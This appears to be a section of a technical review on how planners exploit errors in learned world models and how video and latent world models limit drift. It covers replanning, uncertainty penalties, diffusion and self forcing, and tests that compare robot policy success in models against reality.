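Model-predictive control limits drift because each new plan starts from an observed state, so prediction errors don't carry over from one plan to the next. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics multiply existing errors by 1.1, the error bound is 0.01 after the first step and 0.57 after 20.

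However, the planner chose that first action by comparing the predicted outcomes of whole plans, and the predictions for later steps may be off by as much as 0.57. If the action was a mistake and can't be undone, the planner observes the result too late to correct it. Even if the mistake can be undone, the planner may repeat it because it uses the same model to replan. For example, an agent whose model predicts that it can walk through a wall may walk up to the wall, replan, and try again.

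In Tian and colleagues' experiments, replanning helped more on Wall than on Cube. With each search limited to 10 iterations, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the Wall problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube to a target, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. This may be because an agent in the wrong room can still walk to the door, while a dropped cube is harder to recover, but Tian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

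Replanning can even increase exploitation of the model's errors. To save time, planners usually start each search from the previous solution. Boney and colleagues point out that this amounts to running more search iterations per action, which gives the planner more opportunity to find those errors.

Replanning also doesn't help with a reward that lies beyond the planning horizon, because every new plan ends before reaching it. A longer rollout might reach the reward, but it would be less reliable. The usual alternative is to add a learned value at the end of the plan, as in policy training with short rollouts, but the planner can then exploit errors in that value too.

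### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

A *pessimistic* planner adds a penalty to the predicted cost of plans for which the model may be unreliable. If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's underestimate, no plan can look better than it is. A much smaller penalty can be enough. In the three-plan example, model 1 underestimates the cost of plan C by 4.2, but C's predicted cost is only 0.4 below plan A's, so a penalty of more than 0.4 on C alone makes the planner choose A, the best plan. Penalties can also make the planner reject the best plan. If A is unfamiliar too and gets a penalty of 1, while C gets a large one, the planner chooses B.

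Boney and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible denoiser is

$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. The correction $g(x) - x$ points towards more familiar trajectories and tends to be large for strange ones, so the planner subtracts $\lVert g(x) - x\rVert^2$, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the predicted reward.

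They tested this on HalfCheetah, with three models and five episodes for each:

| Planner | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradient descent | Failed | 12,796 |

The improvement for CEM is smaller than the standard deviations, which are around 3,000. The rescue of gradient descent is much more convincing.

A planner might exploit the errors of a denoiser too, since the denoiser is itself a learned network. Boney and colleagues argue that this won't happen because the denoiser learns the gradient of the density directly. But a network can also get the gradient wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

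Planners can also use the ensemble-disagreement penalty from offline policy training. Like Infoprop's stopping rule, it fails where all the models make the same mistake. Wall is probably such a case, because its training data are faulty. The agent moves twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. DINO-WM learned both, and it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. Models in an ensemble trained on the same data would probably all make the same error.

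Tian and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't depend on disagreement. For their *round-trip check*, they train a small network to infer the actions between two consecutive latent states. They penalize a plan if the actions inferred from its predicted rollout don't match the planned ones. Their models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the network infers only the sum of the actions. On one navigation task, it explained 96% of the variance in that sum, while a network trained to infer each action did no better than predicting the average.

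On Wall, the final plans after 30 iterations of CEM succeeded at these rates:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the data | 52% |
| Penalty for ensemble disagreement | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |

Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 56%. The check also raised success on Cube from 64% to 79%. Limiting the actions didn't help there because 97% of them were already within the normal range.

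The planner may be able to exploit the check too, because success with the check on Wall fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30. The check gave no significant gain for planners that rarely exploited their model, and on one pushing task success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often adding the check makes a planner fail on problems it had solved, which requires running its plans in a simulator or the real environment.

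### Rejecting impossible targets

Some planners use a model to propose *targets*, such as the next state or a more distant subgoal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate evaluator to reject targets that the agent can't reach, instead of penalising unfamiliar ones.

The test game has a sword, a shield and a monster, and the agent needs both items to win. The model can generate a state that never occurs, or one that occurs but can't be reached from the current state. For example, an agent that has picked up the sword can't drop it, so it can never return to a state without the sword.

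The evaluator estimates the number of steps $d(s, g)$ that the agent needs to get from state $s$ to target $g$. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$d(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + d(s', g),$$

with $d = 0$ once the agent reaches the target and $d = \infty$ if the episode ends first. For an impossible target the count never stops, so the estimate keeps rising. The evaluator can only learn this if impossible targets are among its training examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore include targets that the model itself proposes, as in hallucinated replay, and states from other episodes.

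In this game, about 3% of the generated targets could never occur and another 5% were out of reach. The evaluator reduced the number of plans built on such targets, and agents using it did better on new layouts of the game. It also improved Dyna by skipping updates towards predicted next states that the agent couldn't reach in one step. The BorderWorld agent learned to walk into the border from updates of this kind. The tests used 20 runs per method, but covered only small grid worlds where the right answers can be computed.

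Rejection would probably not catch the failures on Wall, because the predicted final state is usually one the agent could reach, but not with the planned actions. Tian and colleagues found that in all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image.

### New data where the planner goes

The most direct remedy is to run the plans, record what happens and retrain the model. This adds real data in the regions where plans reach the model's errors. Ross and Bagnell's alternating method succeeded this way on the simulated helicopter.

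Agrawal and colleagues tried a version of this with gradient-based planning. Their method takes the start and end of an expert trajectory, plans a route between them, runs the actions in the simulator and trains on the result. They compared it with *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. It makes small changes to the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway. All the planners in the table replan:

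| Success | PushT | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, original model | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Gradient descent, new data from plans | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Gradient descent, adversarial training | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| CEM, original model | 92% | 82% | 92% |

New data helped on only one of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause of the gap between predicted and true outcomes. The planner's objective under the model varied unevenly with the actions and had many local minima. Adversarial training smoothed it, but the new data didn't. This explanation fits gradient descent better than CEM, which doesn't use gradients. A planner may also find new model errors to exploit after each round of retraining, in which case more rounds might have helped.

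Adversarial training keeps the target the same when the action changes, so the model learns to respond less to small differences between actions. This makes the predicted cost smoother, but some tasks depend on those differences, and the success rates don't reflect this drawback.

More data can't repair an error that the data contain. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned DINO-WM on corrected positions, which raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% without any penalty. With the same fine-tuning on the original positions, CEM solved only 42% of a subset of 50 problems.

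## How do current video and latent world models limit drift?

A planner's rollout may last five or fifty steps, but a person exploring a generated world may watch thousands of predictions in a row. Drift is easy to see in such a world because the picture blurs, changes colour or gets steadily brighter. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, lists other signs of drift: objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that change over long rollouts, and actions that have different effects at different times.

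A model's video can also look sharp but show the wrong events. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiplayer model of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. During about forty minutes of human play, cars in the model boosted roughly 80 times and jumped 30 times without a key press. In the model, a ball that nobody touches tends to speed up and roll towards a goal, because balls rarely lie still in the training data.

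### Noise on past frames

Most of these video models are diffusion models, so they already learn to remove noise from the frame they generate. The simplest protection against drift is to add noise to the past frames as well:

1. Take a recorded clip and add random noise to the frames that serve as the model's input.
2. Train the model to predict the real next frame from them, usually telling it how strong the noise is.
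3. In use, give the model its own past frames, either as they are or with a little noise added.

Adding noise to the input frames during training hides fine detail, where many of the model's own small errors lie, so the model learns to rely less on that detail. GameNGen, a 2024 model of the shooter game Doom, used this method. Without it, image quality degraded severely within a few dozen frames.

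Noise augmentation resembles hallucinated replay, since both pair a flawed input with the recorded next frame, but it avoids the problem with random outcomes. A noisy picture of a coin showing heads still comes from a recording in which the coin landed heads. If the noise hides the coin completely, the correct prediction gives heads and tails equal probability. A model that receives the noise level as an input can predict this without becoming less certain about clean pictures.

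Adding random noise during training does not teach the model to correct errors such as a missing car or a slow shift in colour, because the noise looks little like them.

Adding noise to past frames can also help when the model receives real frames once deployed. *Next Forcing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot models that predict the next piece of video and work out the actions from it. The robot then acts and observes the real result, so generated frames don't accumulate. Even so, removing the noise from past frames lowered success on simulated two-armed tasks from 75.6% to 69.8%. Consecutive pieces of video look so alike that a model can get a low loss by nearly copying the last one, and noise probably makes copying less effective. Training the model to also predict several later pieces, which copying can't do well, raised success from 75.6% to 85.8%.

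### Diffusion forcing

Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues introduced *diffusion forcing* in 2024. It gives every frame in a training clip its own noise level $k_i$, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the version that many current video models use, frame $x_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = (1-k_i)\,x_i + k_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is pure noise. The model learns to clean every frame, using the noisy frames before it and the actions. In use, past frames have a noise level at or near 0, and the next frame starts at 1 and moves down to 0. Teacher forcing is the special case in which the past frames always have a level of 0 in training too.

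Hu and colleagues compared teacher forcing and diffusion forcing on single-player versions of their model with a billion parameters each. They measured image quality by *FID*, the distance between the features of real and generated images, where lower is better. After four seconds, the length of the training clips, FID was 32.5 with teacher forcing and 10.7 with diffusion forcing. Over longer rollouts, FID with teacher forcing rose to about ten times that with diffusion forcing, which stayed low and flat for five minutes.

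Exposure to noisy inputs may not explain all of this large difference. In these experiments, diffusion forcing trained the model on every frame of a clip at once, while teacher forcing trained it on one frame at a time, so the diffusion-forced model learned from far more frames in the same number of training steps. The standard test setting also adds a little noise to past frames. If Hu and colleagues used it for both models, the teacher-forced model was tested on noisy inputs that were absent from its training.

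### Self forcing

Noisy real frames only stand in for the model's own mistakes. *Self forcing*, which Huang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the real thing. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) sets out the procedure, in which the model generates a video in short pieces called chunks:

1. Generate the first chunk from noise.
2. Feed the finished chunk back through the network and store the resulting internal values in a cache.
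3. Generate the next chunk from new noise and the cache, and repeat until the clip is complete.
4. Compare the generated clip with what a teacher model would produce, and update the model.

The teacher in step 4 is usually a video model that generates all the frames of a clip together, so it doesn't suffer from exposure bias. The usual comparison is *distribution matching distillation*. It adds noise to the generated clip to get $x_\tau$ and estimates, for both the teacher and the model in training, the direction in which clips become more probable. For a distribution $p$, this direction is $s(x_\tau) = \nabla \log p(x_\tau)$. The update for the model's parameters $\theta$ follows

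$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{model}}(x_\tau) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_\tau)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right],$$

where $x$ is the generated clip. Gradient descent thus makes clips more like the teacher's and less like those the model currently overproduces.

Self forcing, like Professor Forcing, avoids the problem with randomness because it doesn't use a recorded clip as the target. But the comparison penalises clips to which the teacher assigns low probability much more than it penalises missing variety, so the model may leave out rare events, as Huszár warned.

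To save memory, self forcing doesn't pass gradients through the cache. The model learns to continue from flawed frames, but an early chunk gets no training signal from the errors it causes in later chunks. Self forcing also doesn't remove all drift. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), researchers have seen colour shifts and blur even in models that train on their own rollouts, so exposure bias can't be the only cause.

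Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SonoWorld*, compared several of these methods on ultrasound video. Their model predicts how the image of a patient's thyroid changes as a probe moves. Every version started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same 33 tracked scans, and then generated 8 seconds of video from one real frame and the recorded probe motion. PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and higher is better. LPIPS is a perceptual distance, so lower is better:

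| Training | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 16.44 | 0.515 |
| Diffusion forcing | 16.22 | 0.525 |
| Rolling forcing | 15.77 | 0.456 |
| Reward forcing | 15.60 | 0.469 |
| Self forcing | 16.37 | 0.436 |
| Original model, all frames together | 16.52 | 0.422 |

Rolling forcing and reward forcing, like self forcing, train the model on its own rollouts. All three beat teacher forcing and diffusion forcing on LPIPS. Teacher forcing scores higher than self forcing on PSNR, but the difference is less than a tenth of the variation between clips, so it means little. PSNR also favours blurry averages, as squared error does, while LPIPS penalises them.

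Diffusion forcing clearly outperformed teacher forcing in Rocket League, but that advantage didn't carry over to ultrasound, where it did slightly worse. This may be because the ultrasound models had all learned to generate video before this stage, so the extra training signal from every frame mattered less.

### The model's own frames with recorded targets

Two recent methods for robots go back to the pairing used in hallucinated replay. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AR Forcing*, train a model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see:

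1. Start with four real frames as context.
2. Add noise of random strength to the real next frame, and have the model remove the noise in a single step.
3. Train the model on its error in that step.
4. Add the model's cleaned-up frame to the context and drop the oldest frame.
5. Repeat for 16 frames, without passing gradients from one step to the next.

The training target is always the recorded frame, even when the context no longer matches the recording. But each frame the model adds to its context started as a noisy copy of the real one. As in Resampling Forcing, the added frame is therefore likely to conflict with the next target only if the noise was heavy.

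The noisy copies also mean these training sequences aren't true rollouts, in which every frame starts from pure noise. Their errors are probably milder than those the model makes in use. On RECON, a set of outdoor robot recordings, training on 16 frames instead of 4 lowered LPIPS after 16 seconds from 0.534 to 0.463. The milder errors may explain why longer training sequences helped here but ruined Talvitie's single model of Shooter.

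The baseline was NWM, a navigation model that trains only on real context. After one second, AR Forcing's LPIPS was lower by 0.06 to 0.08 on all four datasets. After 16 seconds, it was still 0.07 lower on RECON, but only 0.03 and 0.01 lower on two other datasets. On HuRoN, a set of indoor recordings, it was 0.05 higher. If the method mainly removed compounding error, its lead should have grown with time, at least until both models' predictions became poor. AR Forcing also took 7.67 times as much computation to train for the same number of steps.

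The other method comes from *Sword* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains a video model to replace a simulator for robot arms. The method caches the model's own predictions for the training episodes. Early in training, the context consists mostly of real frames, and the chance of using a cached prediction instead gradually rises. The target remains the recorded continuation. This is scheduled sampling for video, and it has the same problem with randomness. The problem is probably small here, because the recordings come from a simulator and the model receives the recorded actions, so little of what happens next is random.

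Without the cached predictions, lighting and brightness became inconsistent late in the rollout. Using them lowered *FVD*, a version of FID for video, from 48.5 to 32.2 on ordinary test episodes and from 110.7 to 86.8 on a test set in which half the episodes had unfamiliar colours and lighting.

The baseline in the main comparison is WoVR, which trains with real context. In one WoVR rollout, the gripper closed by frame 25, before it had reached the object, and opened again by frame 50. After 120 training steps, policies trained inside Sword had a 58.6% success rate, compared with 49.2% for those trained inside WoVR. However, Sword also trains on recordings with altered colours and lighting, so the cached predictions may not explain the whole difference.

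### Predicting features instead of pixels

Many of these models predict compressed latent frames, which a separate decoder turns into pictures. The choice of latent representation affects drift. Hu and colleagues built their world model on DINOv3, an image encoder already trained to extract general visual features, which they kept fixed. An encoder trained from scratch reproduced individual pixels more accurately, but the world model built on it had an FID of 22.5 after four seconds, compared with 10.7 for the DINOv3 model. Its FID also rose 1.7 times as much over five minutes.

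They attribute this to the smoothness of the pretrained representation. Similar scenes have similar latent frames, so a slightly wrong prediction still describes a plausible scene. In the pendulum example, such a prediction is more likely to land on the circle. Two models that predicted pixels directly did far worse, with FIDs of 81 and 105.

Some latent models predict only features, not pictures. V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) learned its features from internet video. For robot control, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the next features from past features and the actions. The loss combines ordinary teacher forcing with a *rollout loss*, a multi-step loss with a horizon of only two steps. The network uses its own first prediction as input for the second, and the loss compares the second prediction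 with the features of the real frame. The robot replans after every action, so it doesn't need long rollouts. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data.

A model that predicts features rather than pixels can leave out detail that it can't predict and a planner doesn't need, such as the texture of a carpet. SkyJEPA's latent model of a quadrotor accumulated error more slowly than a direct model, though the two were also trained differently. However, people can't spot drift by watching a feature rollout.

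Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), a world model of the game Minecraft, combines latent prediction with diffusion forcing. Its network predicts the clean latent frame directly, which is meant to keep small errors from building up in long rollouts. During generation, it also adds slight noise to past frames. Hafner and colleagues trained a policy inside the model, using only recorded play, and then ran it in the real game, where it sometimes mined diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. This result is direct evidence that the rollouts were good enough to learn from, which measures of picture quality cannot provide.

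### Holding a scene constant

A rollout can also go wrong because the relevant frames have left the model's context. The Rocket League model's context holds 20 latent frames, or two seconds of play. In the single-player version, a car that stays out of view for longer than that has often vanished when the camera turns back. The prediction may be a good continuation of the last two seconds, so neither noise nor self forcing would fix this error. The four-player version largely avoids it because another player can usually see the car.

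Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of memory in *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers*. *Explicit* memory stores past frames, a map or a 3D reconstruction outside the network, and the model looks up the relevant part. It keeps walls and furniture in place well, but is hard to update when objects move. *Implicit* memory is the network's internal values for past frames, which are weighted towards recent events.

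WorldWeaver keeps a small set of internal values, called registers, that summarise the shared world of two Minecraft players. After each new frame, it updates the registers from their previous values and the latest frames. During training, separate networks must be able to recover from the registers each player's position and speed, a view from above and a description of the scene. Without this requirement, training would not specify what the registers should store. In use, the model updates the registers from generated frames, so they can drift too. The last stage of training therefore applies self forcing to frames and registers together.

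A memory of generated frames can preserve mistakes as well as correct details. The opening frame is safer to reuse because it is often the only real one. Sword supplies it to the model at every step, which should help keep colours and lighting constant, but the frame is unreliable for locating objects once the robot has moved them.

Extra memory may add little on short rollouts. The ultrasound model produced 33 latent frames in 8 seconds. Its LPIPS was 0.437 with the full cache and 0.440 with only the latest 12 frames cached. Choosing frames by how much the network had used them gave 0.436.

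### How long do generated worlds stay stable?

The published durations measure different things. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, announced in October 2026, generates photorealistic worlds that people can explore and change as they go. Its sessions last up to about two minutes, twice as long as before, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). This session limit doesn't establish how long a world stays consistent. Gemini models plan what happens in the background and keep the world from drifting or becoming inconsistent. Longer sessions still show noticeable visual flaws, as gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) reports.

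Hu and colleagues measured no decline in picture quality over five minutes and saw rollouts run for hours without collapsing. On rare occasions one player's view turned into noise, for instance when a player sat still inside the goal, but the model restored it within moments. The model had learned some self-correction without being specifically trained for it.

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A model that generates realistic footage of a match will get a good FID even if the score, the clock and the position of the ball are all wrong. In one rollout, the game clock barely moved during five seconds of play and even ticked back up. Stable FID over five minutes therefore shows that the images stayed realistic, but not that the model predicted the game correctly.

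### Do the actions still work?

To test how well the models responded to actions, Hu and colleagues trained a network to recognise which keys a player was pressing from 0.4 seconds of video. They ran it on generated video and on the real clip after it had passed through the same encoder and decoder. The *action recoverability ratio* is the network's accuracy on the generated video divided by its accuracy on the real clip. A ratio of 1 means the actions are as visible in the generated video as in the real one. Their latent model reached 0.91, and the two pixel models reached 0.61 and 0.49. The ratio also agreed closely with human judgements of how well the models followed actions.

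Picture quality stopped improving early in training, while the action ratio kept rising, so someone who chose a model by FID alone would stop training too soon. Above roughly 50 hours of recordings, more data left FID unchanged but improved the response to actions, though rare actions remained the hardest. Even a ratio of 1 would show only that the car visibly jumps or turns, not that the ball then moves correctly.

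Given a starting image and a target image, the ultrasound model predicted the result of moving the probe towards the target and of moving it the same distance in the opposite direction. The motion whose predicted image was closer to the target was the correct one in 74.8% of trials (consistent with 77 out of 103), and in 66.7% for a larger displacement. Guessing would give 50%, so the model clearly responds to probe motion, but a planner relying on it would often choose the wrong direction. The researchers ran this test only on the self-forced model, so it can't show whether self forcing helped.

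The AR Forcing experiments do compare training methods on decisions. A planner tried out candidate routes in the model and chose the one that seemed to end closest to the goal image. These are the errors in final position after 16 seconds:

| Dataset | NWM | Self forcing | AR Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 61.4 | 73.1 | 61.1 |
| HuRoN | 78.1 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| SCAND | 42.5 | 52.1 | 31.6 |
| TartanDrive | 124.1 | 139.9 | 100.6 |

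Self forcing did worse than AR Forcing on every dataset, and worse than NWM, even though NWM never trains on its own predictions. Yang and colleagues suggest that matching a distribution mainly improves how the video looks, while training on a recorded target teaches the model what each action does. The method with the best-looking video may therefore not be the best for planning. Still, this is one comparison, and a rival team adapted self forcing to a task it wasn't designed for.

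### Testing the same policies in the model and in reality

A stricter test is to run several robot policies in the world model and on real robots, and compare their success rates. For policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation

$$\rho = \operatorname{Corr}\big(S^{\text{real}}(\pi_i),\, S^{\text{wm}}(\pi_i)\big),$$

where $S^{\text{real}}$ is the success rate in reality and $S^{\text{wm}}$ the rate in the world model. In the usual version, which *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes, the policy sees the generated frames and chooses its next action from them.

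The reported correlations are high. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, using 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding a training signal from the recorded state raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89, with most of the gain on two of the four tasks.

The highest figure, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which tested six policies in 90 sessions each. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. More importantly, the model was given the actions from the real session, so the policies never had to react to generated frames. This was probably a much easier test, since replaying recorded actions gave far less error in Lambert and colleagues' experiments.

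Correlation can also be high when the error is large. If three policies succeed 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in reality and 50%, 60% and 70% in the model, the correlation is exactly 1, but the model overestimates every success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this kind of bias in both models it tested, where tasks were easier than in reality.

In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to the baseline's results predicts 18% success for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time. *DreamTrue* cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, so a model may learn that closing the gripper is followed by lifting the object.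 *ProWorld* adds simulated failures to its training data for this reason.

The choice of policies also matters. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared five world models using three policies on 17 tasks, and took the real success rates from earlier work. This shows which model best reproduces the known differences between those three policies. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model may rank familiar policies correctly and still misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A policy trained inside the world model is especially likely to do both.
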